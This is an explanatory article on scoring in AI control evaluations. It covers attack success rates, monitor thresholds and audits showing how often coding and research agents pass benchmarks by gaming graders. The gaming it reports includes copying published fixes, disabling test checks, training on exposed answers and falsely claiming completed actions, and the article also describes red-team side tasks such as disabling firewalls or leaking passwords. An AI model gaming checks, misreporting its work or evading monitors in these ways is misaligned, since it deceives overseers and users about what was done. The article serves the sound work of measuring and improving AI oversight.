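# Gameable main-task and side-task scorers in AI control evaluations

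## What do the two scorers measure, and what is calculated from them?

A control evaluation tests whether safeguards prevent harm from an AI agent that evaluators assume is trying to cause it. An agent is a language model with tools. It can run code, edit files or search the web, and it works through a long task in many steps without a person approving each one. Developers cannot yet establish what an agent would do in every situation it may meet, so evaluators assume it has harmful aims, whether or not it has them. Researchers call the whole set of safeguards a protocol. Most protocols include a monitor, which is a person or a program (often another language model) that reviews the agent's behaviour and flags suspicious runs.

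Evaluators give the agent a main task, which is ordinary, legitimate work, and a side task, which is a harmful goal they tell it to pursue. In LinuxArena, a set of test environments that the research organisation Redwood Research developed with EquiStamp, the agent operates a real Linux computer. Its main task is software engineering or system administration, and its side task is a security breach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the AI company's tests of its model Claude Mythos 5.1, includes results from an adapted version of LinuxArena.

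The agent pursues both the main task and the side task in an attack run, and only the main task in an honest run. Evaluators also need honest runs to measure how much good work the agent does under the protocol and how often the monitor raises false alarms.

A red team of human or automated evaluators plays the adversary. It builds an attack policy, which is the combination of model, instructions and training that produces the behaviour seen in attack runs. A model given only a plain instruction may refuse or attack clumsily, which makes the protocol look stronger than it is. Researchers call the effort to bring out a system's strongest performance elicitation. In tests of Claude Mythos 5 from June 2026, Anthropic found that better instructions raised the share of side tasks completed unnoticed from almost nothing to 9.2%, with no change to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested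 the same model on its own pairs of main and side tasks, listed limited elicitation among the caveats to its results. A figure from a control evaluation therefore describes a particular attack policy under a particular protocol, and is weaker evidence about the model in general.

### What the scorers inspect

A large evaluation produces far more transcript than people can read, so programs and language models do most of the marking. These automatic checks, called scorers, take evidence from a run and return a verdict, usually yes or no. According to Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, the SHADE-Arena benchmark has scorers for both the main task and the side task in every pair.

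Scorers for programming work rely mostly on test results. Each test runs the agent's code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, and the scorer marks the task as passed if all the tests pass. Other scorers check files, for instance whether a report exists and contains the right totals. Side-task scorers often check the state of the system after the run, such as whether a setting has changed, a service still responds, or data has turned up where it should not be. Where no exact check is possible, a language model judges the work or the transcript against a written description of success.

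All of these measures are indirect. Passing tests show that the code gave the right outputs for the tested cases. A changed setting shows that something changed it, but not that the change would have done damage. Two reasonable scorers can also give different results for the same behaviour. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessors for shortcuts on coding problems, it used a model to classify the solutions and also ran hidden tests, which covered slightly different cases from the tests shown to the model being checked. For the older Claude Opus 4.1, the rate of shortcuts was 14% according to the classifier and 7% according to the hidden tests.

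The monitor also assesses each run, but it is part of the protocol under test, and a company could run the same monitor on its agents in ordinary use. The scorers exist only in the evaluation. They check for a side task that their designers chose in advance, while the monitor has to detect that something is wrong without being told what that task is. A monitor typically gives each run a suspicion score and flags the run if the score passes a threshold. In the Opus 4.5 tests, Anthropic set the threshold so that the monitor flagged about 1% of honest runs. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more honest runs.

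### From verdicts to two rates

In an attack run the evaluators can have three facts on record: whether the side task was done, whether the monitor flagged the run, and whether the main task was done. Under the strictest common rule an attack counts as a success only if all three went the attacker's way:

attack success rate = (attack runs with the side task done, the main task done and no flag) ÷ (all attack runs)

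Subtracting this rate from one gives a figure for the protocol's safety. An attack success rate of 10% corresponds to a safety of 90%.

The formula includes the main task because acceptable work on it gives the agent cover, meaning that a reviewer has no reason to look closer. An agent that neglects its assignment in order to do harm is likely to draw attention eventually, even if the monitor misses the harm itself. Evaluators differ on whether to count main-task performance. The Mythos 5.1 system card describes SHADE-Arena as a test in which the agent has instructions to complete both tasks without raising a separate monitor's suspicion. However, the rate Anthropic reports there counts every run in which the agent completes the side task and the monitor's score stays below the threshold, regardless of how the agent did on the main task.

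The choice of success rule can make a large difference. When Anthropic reported the benchmark's first results in June 2025, it required all three conditions for overall success, and no model exceeded 30%. The strongest models completed the side task without being caught almost 60% of the time. Comparing attack success rates from two publications therefore requires knowing which rule each one used.

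Smaller scoring decisions also affect the results. The 2026 SHADE-Arena results weight each of the 24 tasks equally, however many attempts Anthropic made at it, and exclude attempts that ended in a technical error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives separate rates for runs that completed the side task, runs that were flagged, and runs that completed the side task without being flagged. The monitor flagged more runs than there were completed side tasks, partly because a failed attempt can still look suspicious. Subtracting the flagged rate from the completion rate would therefore give a meaningless figure for the attack success rate.

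Usefulness, the other main result, is the share of main tasks that the agent completes in honest runs under a protocol. Evaluators need this measure because a protocol that blocks everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. A company choosing between protocols wants low attack success and high usefulness, and usually has to trade one against the other. The main-task scorer can affect both numbers. It determines whether an honest run counts as useful work and, under the stricter rule, whether the agent completed the main task as cover for an attack.

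### Gaming and the evaluator's intent

Each scorer stands in for a judgement its designer would make with unlimited time. An agent games a scorer when it satisfies the scorer without achieving what the designer meant the scorer to detect.

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. It divides cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a security exercise. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found both kinds in its logs. On one coding benchmark, models disabled some of the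 checks in the tests so that the tests passed. On a cybersecurity benchmark, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specific flaw the task was about, and the scorer accepted the crash. Such cases made up at least 0.2% of the logs on the coding benchmark and 4.8% on the cybersecurity benchmark.

Grader gaming is a form of reward hacking, an older term from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. If the reward has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it. NIST's *Background* to its findings notes that evaluators now face the same problem as people who design training tasks. The models they test are good at solving problems and may have learned such tricks in training. An agent that can write and run its own code also has many more ways to reach an unintended solution than a model that only answers questions.

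NIST uses the evaluator's intent to decide whether a solution is out of bounds, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or understood, or should have understood, that the solution was not allowed. A model that misreads an ambiguous instruction can therefore make the measurement invalid even if it is not to blame.

In one of the Mythos Preview tests, the agent had to train a model on some data and submit predictions. It found the correct answers and the scoring code, and used them to build an unfairly accurate model. According to Anthropic, it had also come across a comment in the task's source code saying that such behaviour would be interesting to observe, and in its reasoning it cited this as a possible sign that the behaviour was permissible. Whether the agent was being dishonest is debatable, but settling its motive would add little, because either way the score did not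 reliably measure its ability to train models from the data provided, which the task was meant to test.

The question of motive is even odder in a control evaluation, because in attack runs the evaluators have told the agent to misbehave. The evaluator also has a separate intention for each task, and both need to be stated carefully. In the crashed server example, the crash is a gamed result if the evaluator wants to know whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, but a real success if the side task is to put the server out of action by any means, even though the agent's behaviour is the same in both cases.

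According to NIST, an invalid measurement causes two practical problems. The results may lack external validity, which means they don't carry over to the world outside the test. Comparisons between models also become unfair, because a model that follows the intent of its instructions scores lower than one that takes a shortcut.

### Counting the errors

A scorer's false-positive rate, α, is the share of true failures that it records as successes. Its false-negative rate, β, is the share of true successes that it records as failures. A success or failure is "true" if a careful person with full access to the run would judge it so, based on the evaluator's intent. These rates do not include a monitor's false alarms, in which it flags an honest run.

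In this invented example, a red team carries out 1,000 attack runs. The main task is done properly in every run and the monitor flags none of them, so the result depends only on the side task. The attack succeeds in 100 runs, of which the side-task scorer records 80 and misses 20. The attack fails in the other 900, but the scorer wrongly records 45 of them as successes.

| | Scorer records success | Scorer records failure | Total |
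|---|---|---|---|
| Attack really succeeds | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Attack really fails | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The evaluators report an attack success rate of 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%, when the true rate is 10%. The scorer marks 45 of the 900 failures as successes, so α is 5%, and 20 of the 100 successes as failures, so β is 20%. Although β is four times as large as α, the reported rate is too high because there are nine times as many failures as successes. The two kinds of error partly offset each other, so the total is off by only 25 even though the scorer is wrong about 65 runs.

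The 45 runs are unearned passes, which are successes recorded without the intended work being done. They make up 36% of the 125 recorded successes. This figure is easy to confuse with α, the share of the 900 true failures that were recorded as successes, which is 5%. The same scorer can sound much more trustworthy when it is described by the 5% than by the 36%. Some unearned passes may come from gaming and others from a bug in the scorer, but both affect the rate in the same way. Evaluators see only the bottom row of the table, and someone has to check the runs to fill in the rest.

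### Where an error can enter

Scoring errors can distort a control evaluation in four places. One is the side-task verdict, as in the example. The attack success rate rises if the scorer counts harm that did not happen and falls if it misses harm that did.

The example assumed that the main-task verdict was correct, but in practice it may be wrong. If success requires completing both tasks, an agent that games the main-task scorer gets credit for concealing the side task, even though a reviewer who opened the work might see at once that something was wrong. In honest runs, the same scoring error makes the protocol look more useful than it is.

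Scoring errors can also affect which attack policy is chosen. Red teams try many candidates and keep the ones that score best. For the Mythos 5.1 results, Anthropic searched automatically for effective instructions and reported the highest-scoring set for each model and condition. This is a sensible way to look for the strongest attack, but the search relies only on recorded successes. If the scorer can be fooled, the winning policy may score highest partly because it fools the scorer.

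Finally, scorer errors can distort comparisons between protocols. Using the same scorers for two protocols does not cancel out the errors if α or β differs between the protocols. For example, a protocol that restricts the agent's tools may also prevent some ways of gaming the side-task scorer. Part of the drop in recorded attack success would then come from fewer unearned passes rather than from preventing real attacks.

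## How often do AI agents pass tasks by gaming the grader?

Most of the evidence on unearned passes comes from ordinary benchmarks, where agents fix software or carry out research and have no side task. These tasks closely resemble the main tasks of a control evaluation and use the same kinds of scorers. The share of passes that are unearned ranges from zero to almost three quarters, and the same model can be near the bottom of that range on one benchmark and near the top on another.

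### An audit of 3,810 passing runs

The broadest count comes from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026), which audited 3,810 runs that a benchmark's own scorer had marked as passed. The runs form 29 cohorts, each pairing one model with one of five benchmarks. The audit excluded failed runs, so it can reveal false successes but not false failures.

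A program first searched each run for warning signs, such as the agent reading the project's version history, contacting outside websites or opening files that the scorer relies on. A language model then read the run, the submitted work and the scorer's output, and labelled the pass legitimate, unearned or a violation. A violation is an unearned pass where the record also shows a specific way around the evaluation, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

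A second model then challenged each verdict. If the first judge had called a pass legitimate, the second model looked for evidence of a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first judge had called it unearned, the second model saw the verdict and the reasons for it, and checked the cited evidence. If the two disagreed, another model decided. Every pass counted as legitimate until a judge found evidence against it, so the totals for unearned passes are more likely to be too low than too high.

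Two cases from a benchmark in which agents write software tests show the difference between gaming the scorer and passing because of its error. In one, the agent downloaded the project's own finished test file and copied it, which is a violation. In the other, the agent wrote all seven required tests, and they worked, but it put them in a new file instead of an existing one, as the marking criteria required. The scorer should not have passed that work, but nothing suggests that the agent was trying to fool it.

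Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They chose the same label for 31, and the automated judges matched them on all 31. On the other eight, the same researcher was always stricter. The judges therefore do well on clear cases, but their accuracy on borderline ones is unknown because the researchers had no agreed answer for those. On the simpler question of whether a pass was earned, the two researchers agreed on 34 of the 39 runs. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25, partly because the sample was so lopsided that chance alone would produce a lot of agreement.

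The table gives results for two of the benchmarks. In SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI built, agents must make real changes to existing software projects. Terminal-Bench has varied command-line tasks. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models. Each developer's models passed a shared set of tasks, though the newest model sometimes passed only part of the set.

| Benchmark | Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations (95% interval) | All unearned passes |
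|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% (15–38%) | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% (60–84%) | 73% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% (4–25%) | 11% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% (1–7%) | 30% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% (59–76%) | 70% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% (0–4%) | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 1% (0–8%) | 3% |
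| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 4% (2–12%) | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Fable 5 | 67 | 1% (0–8%) | 3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 3% (1–10%) | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.5 | 78 | 1% (0–7%) | 3% |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 | 13% (7–22%) | 13% |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 0% (0–5%) | 0% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the violation rate rose steeply and then fell sharply for both developers' models. The rise for Anthropic's models may be understated, because a violation in any passing attempt marks the whole task, and Opus 4.7 had more chances to be flagged, with three attempts at each task to Fable 5's one. On Terminal-Bench, the Claude models had violations on one, three, one and two tasks out of 67, too few to establish a trend. Only GPT-5.6 Sol stands out, with violations on 10 of 78 tasks.

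The last column matters more for a control evaluation than the one before it, because the scoring error is the same whatever the agent's motive. GPT-5.1 Codex had almost no violations, yet 30% of its passes were unearned. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, Fable 5 had violations on 2 of 21 passed tasks and unearned passes without violations on 8 more.

### How a gamed task can drop out of the rate

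The fall from 73% to 11% is partly due to how the rate is calculated, because it covers only tasks that a model passed. When a model stops gaming a task that it can't solve honestly, it fails the task, and the task drops out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks in the comparison. Fable 5 had gamed 12 of those 13, so it had gamed a somewhat smaller share of the remaining 36.

To measure the effect of the change in the set of tasks, Luo and colleagues recalculated the rate for the older model, Fable 5, on those 36 tasks alone. It had gamed 24 of them, or 67%. On the same tasks, then, the rate fell from 67% to 11%, and the change in the set of tasks explains only about 7 points of the original difference.

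In the full results, Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks it attempted, but 39 of those passes were violations, leaving 13 legitimate ones. Fable 5.1 passed 36, of which 32 were legitimate. The newer model's benchmark score was therefore lower, at 51% compared with 74%, even though it had more than twice as many legitimate passes.

The audit can't establish that better training caused the improvement. Most of the violations that disappeared had involved agents finding the reference solution, often in the project's version history. Their ability to do this depends on their access to the history and the internet, and Luo and colleagues left each cohort's settings as they found them. A change in the test environment between one model and the next could account for some of the drop.

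### Looking up an answer the agent could have worked out

An audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reached a similar conclusion about SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports the results of an automated auditor that reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor's input included the problem and the agent's actions but not whether the run had passed. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the version history. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the answer instead of deriving it.

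Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history sealed and internet access restricted, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If 63% of the passes in the original run came from retrieval, the model passed about 55 of every 100 tasks that way, yet its score fell by only 14 points. The model could apparently have solved most of those 55 tasks without looking up the fix. Evaluators therefore cannot infer how much gaming inflates a score from the share of passes that were gamed, or the reverse.

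The 73% may still include some answers that models remembered from training, which sealing the environment doesn't prevent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit which found that frontier models could reproduce details of solutions when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after an audit estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken.

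Cursor sells its own model, Composer 2.5, so it has an interest in how rival models score. But Composer lost 20.7 points under the stricter conditions, more than any other model in the study.

### Open-ended research and narrow programming

An agent's opportunities to game a task depend heavily on how much of the evaluation it controls. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 17 models one session on each of 38 tasks. They instructed the agents to reach a passing score and neither encouraged nor forbade gaming. A language model then read the full record of each session, using automatic checks for events such as access to hidden answers or changes to the scorer.

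Agents gamed 30.5% of the sessions on 20 open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of those on 18 narrower tasks, which required a specific piece of working code. A typical narrow task was to speed up an encryption routine. All 17 models gamed at least three tasks. In one research task, agents had to build an evaluation for another model, and the scorer accepted whatever result that evaluation reported. In another, they had to train a text classifier in a workspace where they could read the test answers, and some models trained the classifier on those answers.

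The researchers put a known weakness into every scorer, including those for the narrow tasks, so the low rate on those tasks can't be due to a lack of loopholes. However, exploiting a loophole in a narrow task often took some programming, whereas in the research tasks a small choice about data or reporting could be enough. The 30.5% rate also comes from deliberately weak scorers, and agents should game a benchmark less often if its designers tried to close the loopholes. The grouping is imperfect too, since the research group includes a few tasks such as speeding up a sorting program. Huang and colleagues still found that task structure explained much more of the variation than the choice of model did.

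In 51 gamed runs where the researchers could identify the first sign of gaming, it typically appeared 71% of the way through. In about half of these runs, it followed the agent's discovery of something exploitable, such as exposed answers or a lenient scoring rule. A short trial run could therefore end before the agent found a loophole or resorted to using it.

A year earlier, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found a similar contrast when testing an early version of OpenAI's o3 (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). The model gamed the grader in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually gamed the grader in every run.

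METR suggested several reasons for the gap between RE-Bench and HCAST. Agents could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to get around and may have prompted them to try. The tasks may also have been harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different. Part of the gap could come from how METR counted cases, since it used a different method for each set. On RE-Bench, its staff read suspiciously high-scoring runs and then, for three groups of tasks, every run. Looking for suspiciously high scores was no use on HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail, so another model picked out runs for people to check. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of a different model, each missed cases that the other caught.

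### Do more capable models game more?

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they do it more often is mixed. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written instructions and so can be passed only by cheating, stronger models generally cheated more, except for the Claude models. Cursor's audit found the same trend, except for the GPT models. On SpecBench, which compares results on visible and hidden tests, more capable models gamed less.

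The Scale AI audit supports either view, depending on which models are compared. On SWE-bench Pro, 25 tasks had violations with Fable 5 but not with the older Opus 4.7, and one had violations only with Opus 4.7. Violations then fell with Fable 5.1. They also rose and then fell across OpenAI's models, and Scale AI's tests are not the only ones to show the peak. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The cheating made METR's estimate of the model's abilities unreliable.

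Comparisons across many models at one time don't clearly show whether more capable models game tasks more often. Huang and colleagues ranked their models by how often they gamed tasks without prompting and by general ability. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With SWE-bench Pro scores as the measure of ability, it was −0.41, so higher scorers tended to game somewhat less. But SWE-bench Pro is a questionable measure of ability here, because many of its passes come from gaming.

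An older experiment helps to explain the disagreement. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks with natural shortcuts. The two models that completed the most tasks were Claude Opus 4.5, which never used a shortcut, and o3, which did so 11.8% of the time. When Thaman made the tasks harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, every model's rate rose, to 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and 19.6% for o3.

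If difficulty leads models to game the grader, a stronger model should have less need to do so because it gets stuck less often, but it is also better at finding loopholes. Which effect is larger would depend on how hard the tasks are for that model. Training matters too, and developers may be discouraging gaming more effectively in some models than in others. On this account, gaming is unlikely to rise or fall steadily with capability, and an evaluator can't assume that a newer model will game the grader more or less than an older one.

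### Measuring the rate in the setting used

How much a model games one benchmark can be a poor guide to how much it games another, as results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. In Cursor's comparison, sealing the leaks lowered the model's SWE-bench Pro score by less than one point, which suggests that it had gained little from them. But Rogero cites a METR report in which the same model tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of another benchmark, MirrorCode. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is a change in score and the other is a share of attempts, but someone who had seen only the first would not have expected the second.

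How often agents try to cheat can differ greatly from how often they pass by cheating. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine coding models on 20 difficult tasks in an environment with no internet access and no trace of the later fix. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks and usually after an honest attempt had stalled. These searches could not yield a copied solution because there was none to find. If the environment had leaked the fix, the same models might have produced many unearned passes.

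Instructions also affect how often agents game tasks, but not predictably. METR gave o3 the same research task with several wordings, running each 20 times. With the original prompt, o3 planned to game the task in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and a request to use only methods the designer probably intended coincided with a rise to 95%. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), however, reports that newer research agents rarely gamed tasks in preliminary experiments when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. Both the models and the tasks differ from METR's, so the improvement may not carry over to other work. Jain also noticed more gaming attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

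In control evaluations, the red team's instructions could make the agent more willing to game the main task, or more careful to do it properly to avoid attention. Honest runs lack these instructions, so the rate of gaming measured in them may not hold for attack runs. The rate can also differ between protocols, for example when one restricts the agent's tools.

A scorer's false-positive rate, α, therefore varies with the model being scored. We can estimate it roughly from the full SWE-bench Pro figures if we assume that every recorded failure was real. Fable 5 failed to do the intended work on 57 of 70 tasks, and the scorer passed 39 of those 57, so α was 68%. Fable 5.1 failed to do the intended work on 38 tasks, and the scorer passed 4 of them, so α was 11%. An evaluator who measured α with Fable 5 and reused it for Fable 5.1 would have overestimated it by a factor of about six.

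Evaluators therefore need to estimate the rate from the runs they are scoring, separately for attack runs and honest runs and for each protocol they compare. Estimates from small samples will often be imprecise. GPT-5.5 had no violations on 48 passed tasks in the test-writing benchmark, but the 95% interval for its true rate extends to 7.4%. If a control evaluation reports an attack success rate of a few per cent, an error of that size could be larger than the result.

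## How can a side-task scorer credit harm that did not happen, or miss harm that did?

Those gaming rates all come from main tasks. Side tasks add another scoring problem because evaluators don't want real harm to occur. Nobody in a test environment loses money or acts on a false figure, so the scorer has to look for a trace the harm would leave, such as a changed file or setting.

In a hypothetical example, the agent's main task is to tidy the layout of a monthly sales report, and its side task is to make the report's totals wrong. The report displays totals from a separate file. The scorer checks only whether that file changed, based on when the agent last saved it, but the evaluator wants to know whether someone opening the report would see wrong totals. Saving the file and falsifying the totals usually happen together, but the agent could save the file without making the totals wrong,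 or make the report show wrong totals without saving the file.

### Credit for harm that did not happen

An agent that opens the totals file, adjusts the spacing and saves it has changed the file but none of the figures. An agent that tries to alter a total may type the new figure into a cell that the report doesn't display. The scorer records a success in both cases, although the reader still sees the right totals.

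Real agents also leave evidence of actions they did not complete. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that did not complete a flight booking but told the user it had, and entered both flights in the user's calendar as confirmed. A scorer that looked for the flights in the calendar would have recorded a completed booking.

A scorer can also count an attempt as a success. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran several models as agents on 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios. A model judge labelled whether each step served the side task, and the benchmark's scorers checked whether the agent had achieved the side task by the end. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B took at least one side-task step in 349 of 350 attack runs but completed the side task in only 289. A scorer that counted any such step as a success would have given a success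 rate of almost 100% instead of 83%.

If an agent falsifies a total and then restores the right figure before it finishes, a scorer that relies on the file's save time may still credit it with harm. Checking the final state avoids this error. BashArena, a benchmark of system administration and programming tasks that Hollinsworth and colleagues also used, scores each side task once, on the state of the machine when the run ends. Some honest agents in BashArena switched off a firewall while looking for a fault and later switched it back on, which a check of the final state would ignore. Whether a scorer should ignore a temporary change depends on the harm the evaluator has in mind. If the agent emailed the false report to the company's directors before restoring the total, a check of the final state would miss that harm.

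Honest work can leave the same trace as the side task. If the main task includes adding a late sale, an agent that ignores the side task will still save the totals file. BashArena gives some idea of how common such overlaps are. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran three large models on 628 main tasks, with one honest run and four attack runs for each. The four side tasks were granting a user extra rights, disabling a firewall, downloading malware and leaking passwords. No monitor ran, so the first row of the table gives side-task completion rates, not attack success rates. The other rows count honest runs, about 627 per model.

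| | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side task completed in attack runs (lowest to highest of the four) | 81–92% | 66–83% | 85–98% |
| Honest runs with commands that mention the firewall's list of allowed addresses | 428 | 448 | 489 |
| Honest runs with commands that mention a sensitive file | 85 | 137 | 295 |
| Honest runs with commands that mention unrestricted rights for a user | 29 | 17 | 25 |
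| Honest runs with commands that mention switching off the firewall | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Honest runs with a step that the model judge labelled as side-task work | 149 | 78 | 45 |

The command counts come from a search for particular strings of text, which doesn't show why the agent ran a command. Often the main task required the command. In 610 of the 628 tasks, for instance, the agent can reach a database server only after adding it to the firewall's list of allowed addresses.

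Hollinsworth and colleagues did not run the side-task scorer on honest runs, so these counts are not its false positives and the table gives no estimate of its α. Many of the matches would not have satisfied the scorer. For example, its test for extra rights applies to one named account, whereas the text search covers any user.

The model judge marked at least one step as side-task work in 7% to 24% of the honest runs, depending on the agent. Almost all of these labels concerned the firewall. Two models judged a sample of the steps again and agreed with at least 95% of the labels, which suggests that the errors came from the judge's rules rather than from chance. One rule counted removing any block as weakening the firewall, even if the main task had planted that block. A scorer with the same rule could credit harm to an agent that was only doing its assigned work.

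### When a claim of success sways a model judge

Suppose the evaluator replaces the check on the totals file with a language model that judges the transcript. An agent whose edit failed might still write that it altered the totals, and the judge might credit it with completing the side task.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether judges make this mistake on customer-service tasks, where a database shows what the agent did. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action. Advani gave five models a sample of runs and asked them to tell these false claims from real successes. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions,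 even when given the full task specification.

Confident language partly explains the judges' errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. But removing the closing message raised the best result only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the judges also had trouble telling from the rest of the transcript whether the action had succeeded.

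Advani reports similar results on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where the best judge reached 0.54. All the runs in that comparison failed, but the agent claimed success in some and admitted failure in others. A judge that correctly gave every run the same high failure score would get 0.5, so the AppWorld figure is weak evidence of error. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. In the study with the flight booking, the model judge generally noticed when an agent claimed success but its tool calls showed that it had not finished the task.

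A program that inspects the result directly does not depend on the agent's account. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared this kind of check with a model judge on 120 runs in which agents operated ordinary software. The programmed check matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the judge matched it on 95. The judge often had to infer the outcome from the part of a screen it could see, while the program could read the software's exact state.

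In an attack run, the agent has a reason not to mention the side task where a monitor could read it, but some agents do so anyway. Hollinsworth and colleagues searched the agents' visible text and commands in BashArena attack runs for phrases such as "side task". Depending on the side task, matches appeared in 125 to 423 of 628 runs by Qwen3.5-397B, but in 8 to 24 by Kimi K3. A judge that takes such statements as evidence of success could therefore have a different α for each agent, even if the agents do equally little harm.

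### Harm that goes unrecorded

A scorer's designer may not foresee every way to cause the harm. In the invented case, the agent could leave the totals file alone and make the report display last year's totals instead. The reader would see wrong figures, but the scorer would find the file unchanged and record the side task as failed.

BashArena limits this problem by telling the agent how it will test for success and naming the targets. If the agent causes similar harm to another target, it has not done the assigned side task, so the scorer is right to record a failure. However, the result covers only the named targets, and an agent that knows the test can try to produce the trace the scorer checks for instead of causing the harm. A red team that keeps its highest-scoring attacks could end up selecting attacks that do this.

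Harm can also consist of many small choices, none of which is clearly wrong. In one SHADE-Arena scenario, the agent allocates money to charities, and its side task is to favour a particular recipient. The benchmark's scorer passed Kimi K3 on the side task in 24 of 25 attack runs, while the model judge that labelled individual steps found side-task work in only 4. The judge's rules left it undecided about allocations that favoured the recipient, so it may have missed real harm. But the scorer may have credited allocations that an honest agent could have made. In the same scenario, the judge labelled steps as side-task work in 10 of 25 honest runs by Qwen3.5-397B, which shows how hard it is to tell honest allocations from harmful ones. Running the side-task scorer on the honest runs would have helped to show whether it credits honest allocations.

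A scorer can also miss harm because it runs too early. If the agent changes the formula that recalculates the totals every Monday, a scorer that runs on Friday will check totals that are still correct. The four side tasks in BashArena should all take effect immediately, so a single check at the end of the run is reasonable. For side tasks with delayed effects, the evaluator would have to keep the environment running or move its clock forward before scoring.

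Other false negatives come from brittle matching, where the scorer accepts only one form of a successful result. A scorer that expects a total to be exactly 10% too high will reject one that is 12% too high. A check that requires a change in the saved state can also miss a success. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an agent that tried to create a routine in an app. The saved states before and after the run looked identical, so a strict program would have recorded a failure, although the agent's actions showed that it had succeeded. The proposed remedy is to have a model judge read the program's findings together with the transcript, but this brings back some of the risk that a confident claim will mislead the judge.

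*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compared a strict scorer with human labels on a small sample of single responses. The scorer missed both responses that people had marked positive for one model, and two of the three for another. It fired only three times in the whole study, twice wrongly. These counts are far too small to estimate an error rate, but they show that a scorer that rarely fires can still be wrong when it does.

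Programming mistakes can have the same effects. Hollinsworth and colleagues found two in a SHADE-Arena scenario about work tickets. The main-task scorer compared a score between 0 and 1 with a pass mark of 80, so no run could pass. The side-task scorer had one condition reversed, which can make it credit harm that did not happen or miss harm that did. They excluded the scenario from their success rates.

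### A side task that makes the main-task tests easier to pass

The side task can also change the main-task score, which in BashArena is the share of a task's tests that pass. Three of the four side tasks lowered Kimi K3's score, from 74.3% in honest runs to between 69.5% and 70.9%. But all three models got their highest main-task scores when the side task was to disable the firewall. With that side task, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra scored 4 to 6 points higher than in honest runs.

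Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the firewall could have blocked some of the tests, but they did not check this. If it did, some correct work in honest runs fails tests that it would pass with the firewall off. The main-task scorer would then have a higher β in honest runs than in these attack runs. Evaluators would underestimate how useful the agent is under the protocol, and an attacking agent would get more credit for its main-task work than an honest agent gets for equally good work.

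Alternatively, disabling the firewall may have made the main task itself easier, in which case the higher scores reflect better work. Evaluators could check this by testing the finished work from one run with the firewall on and then off.

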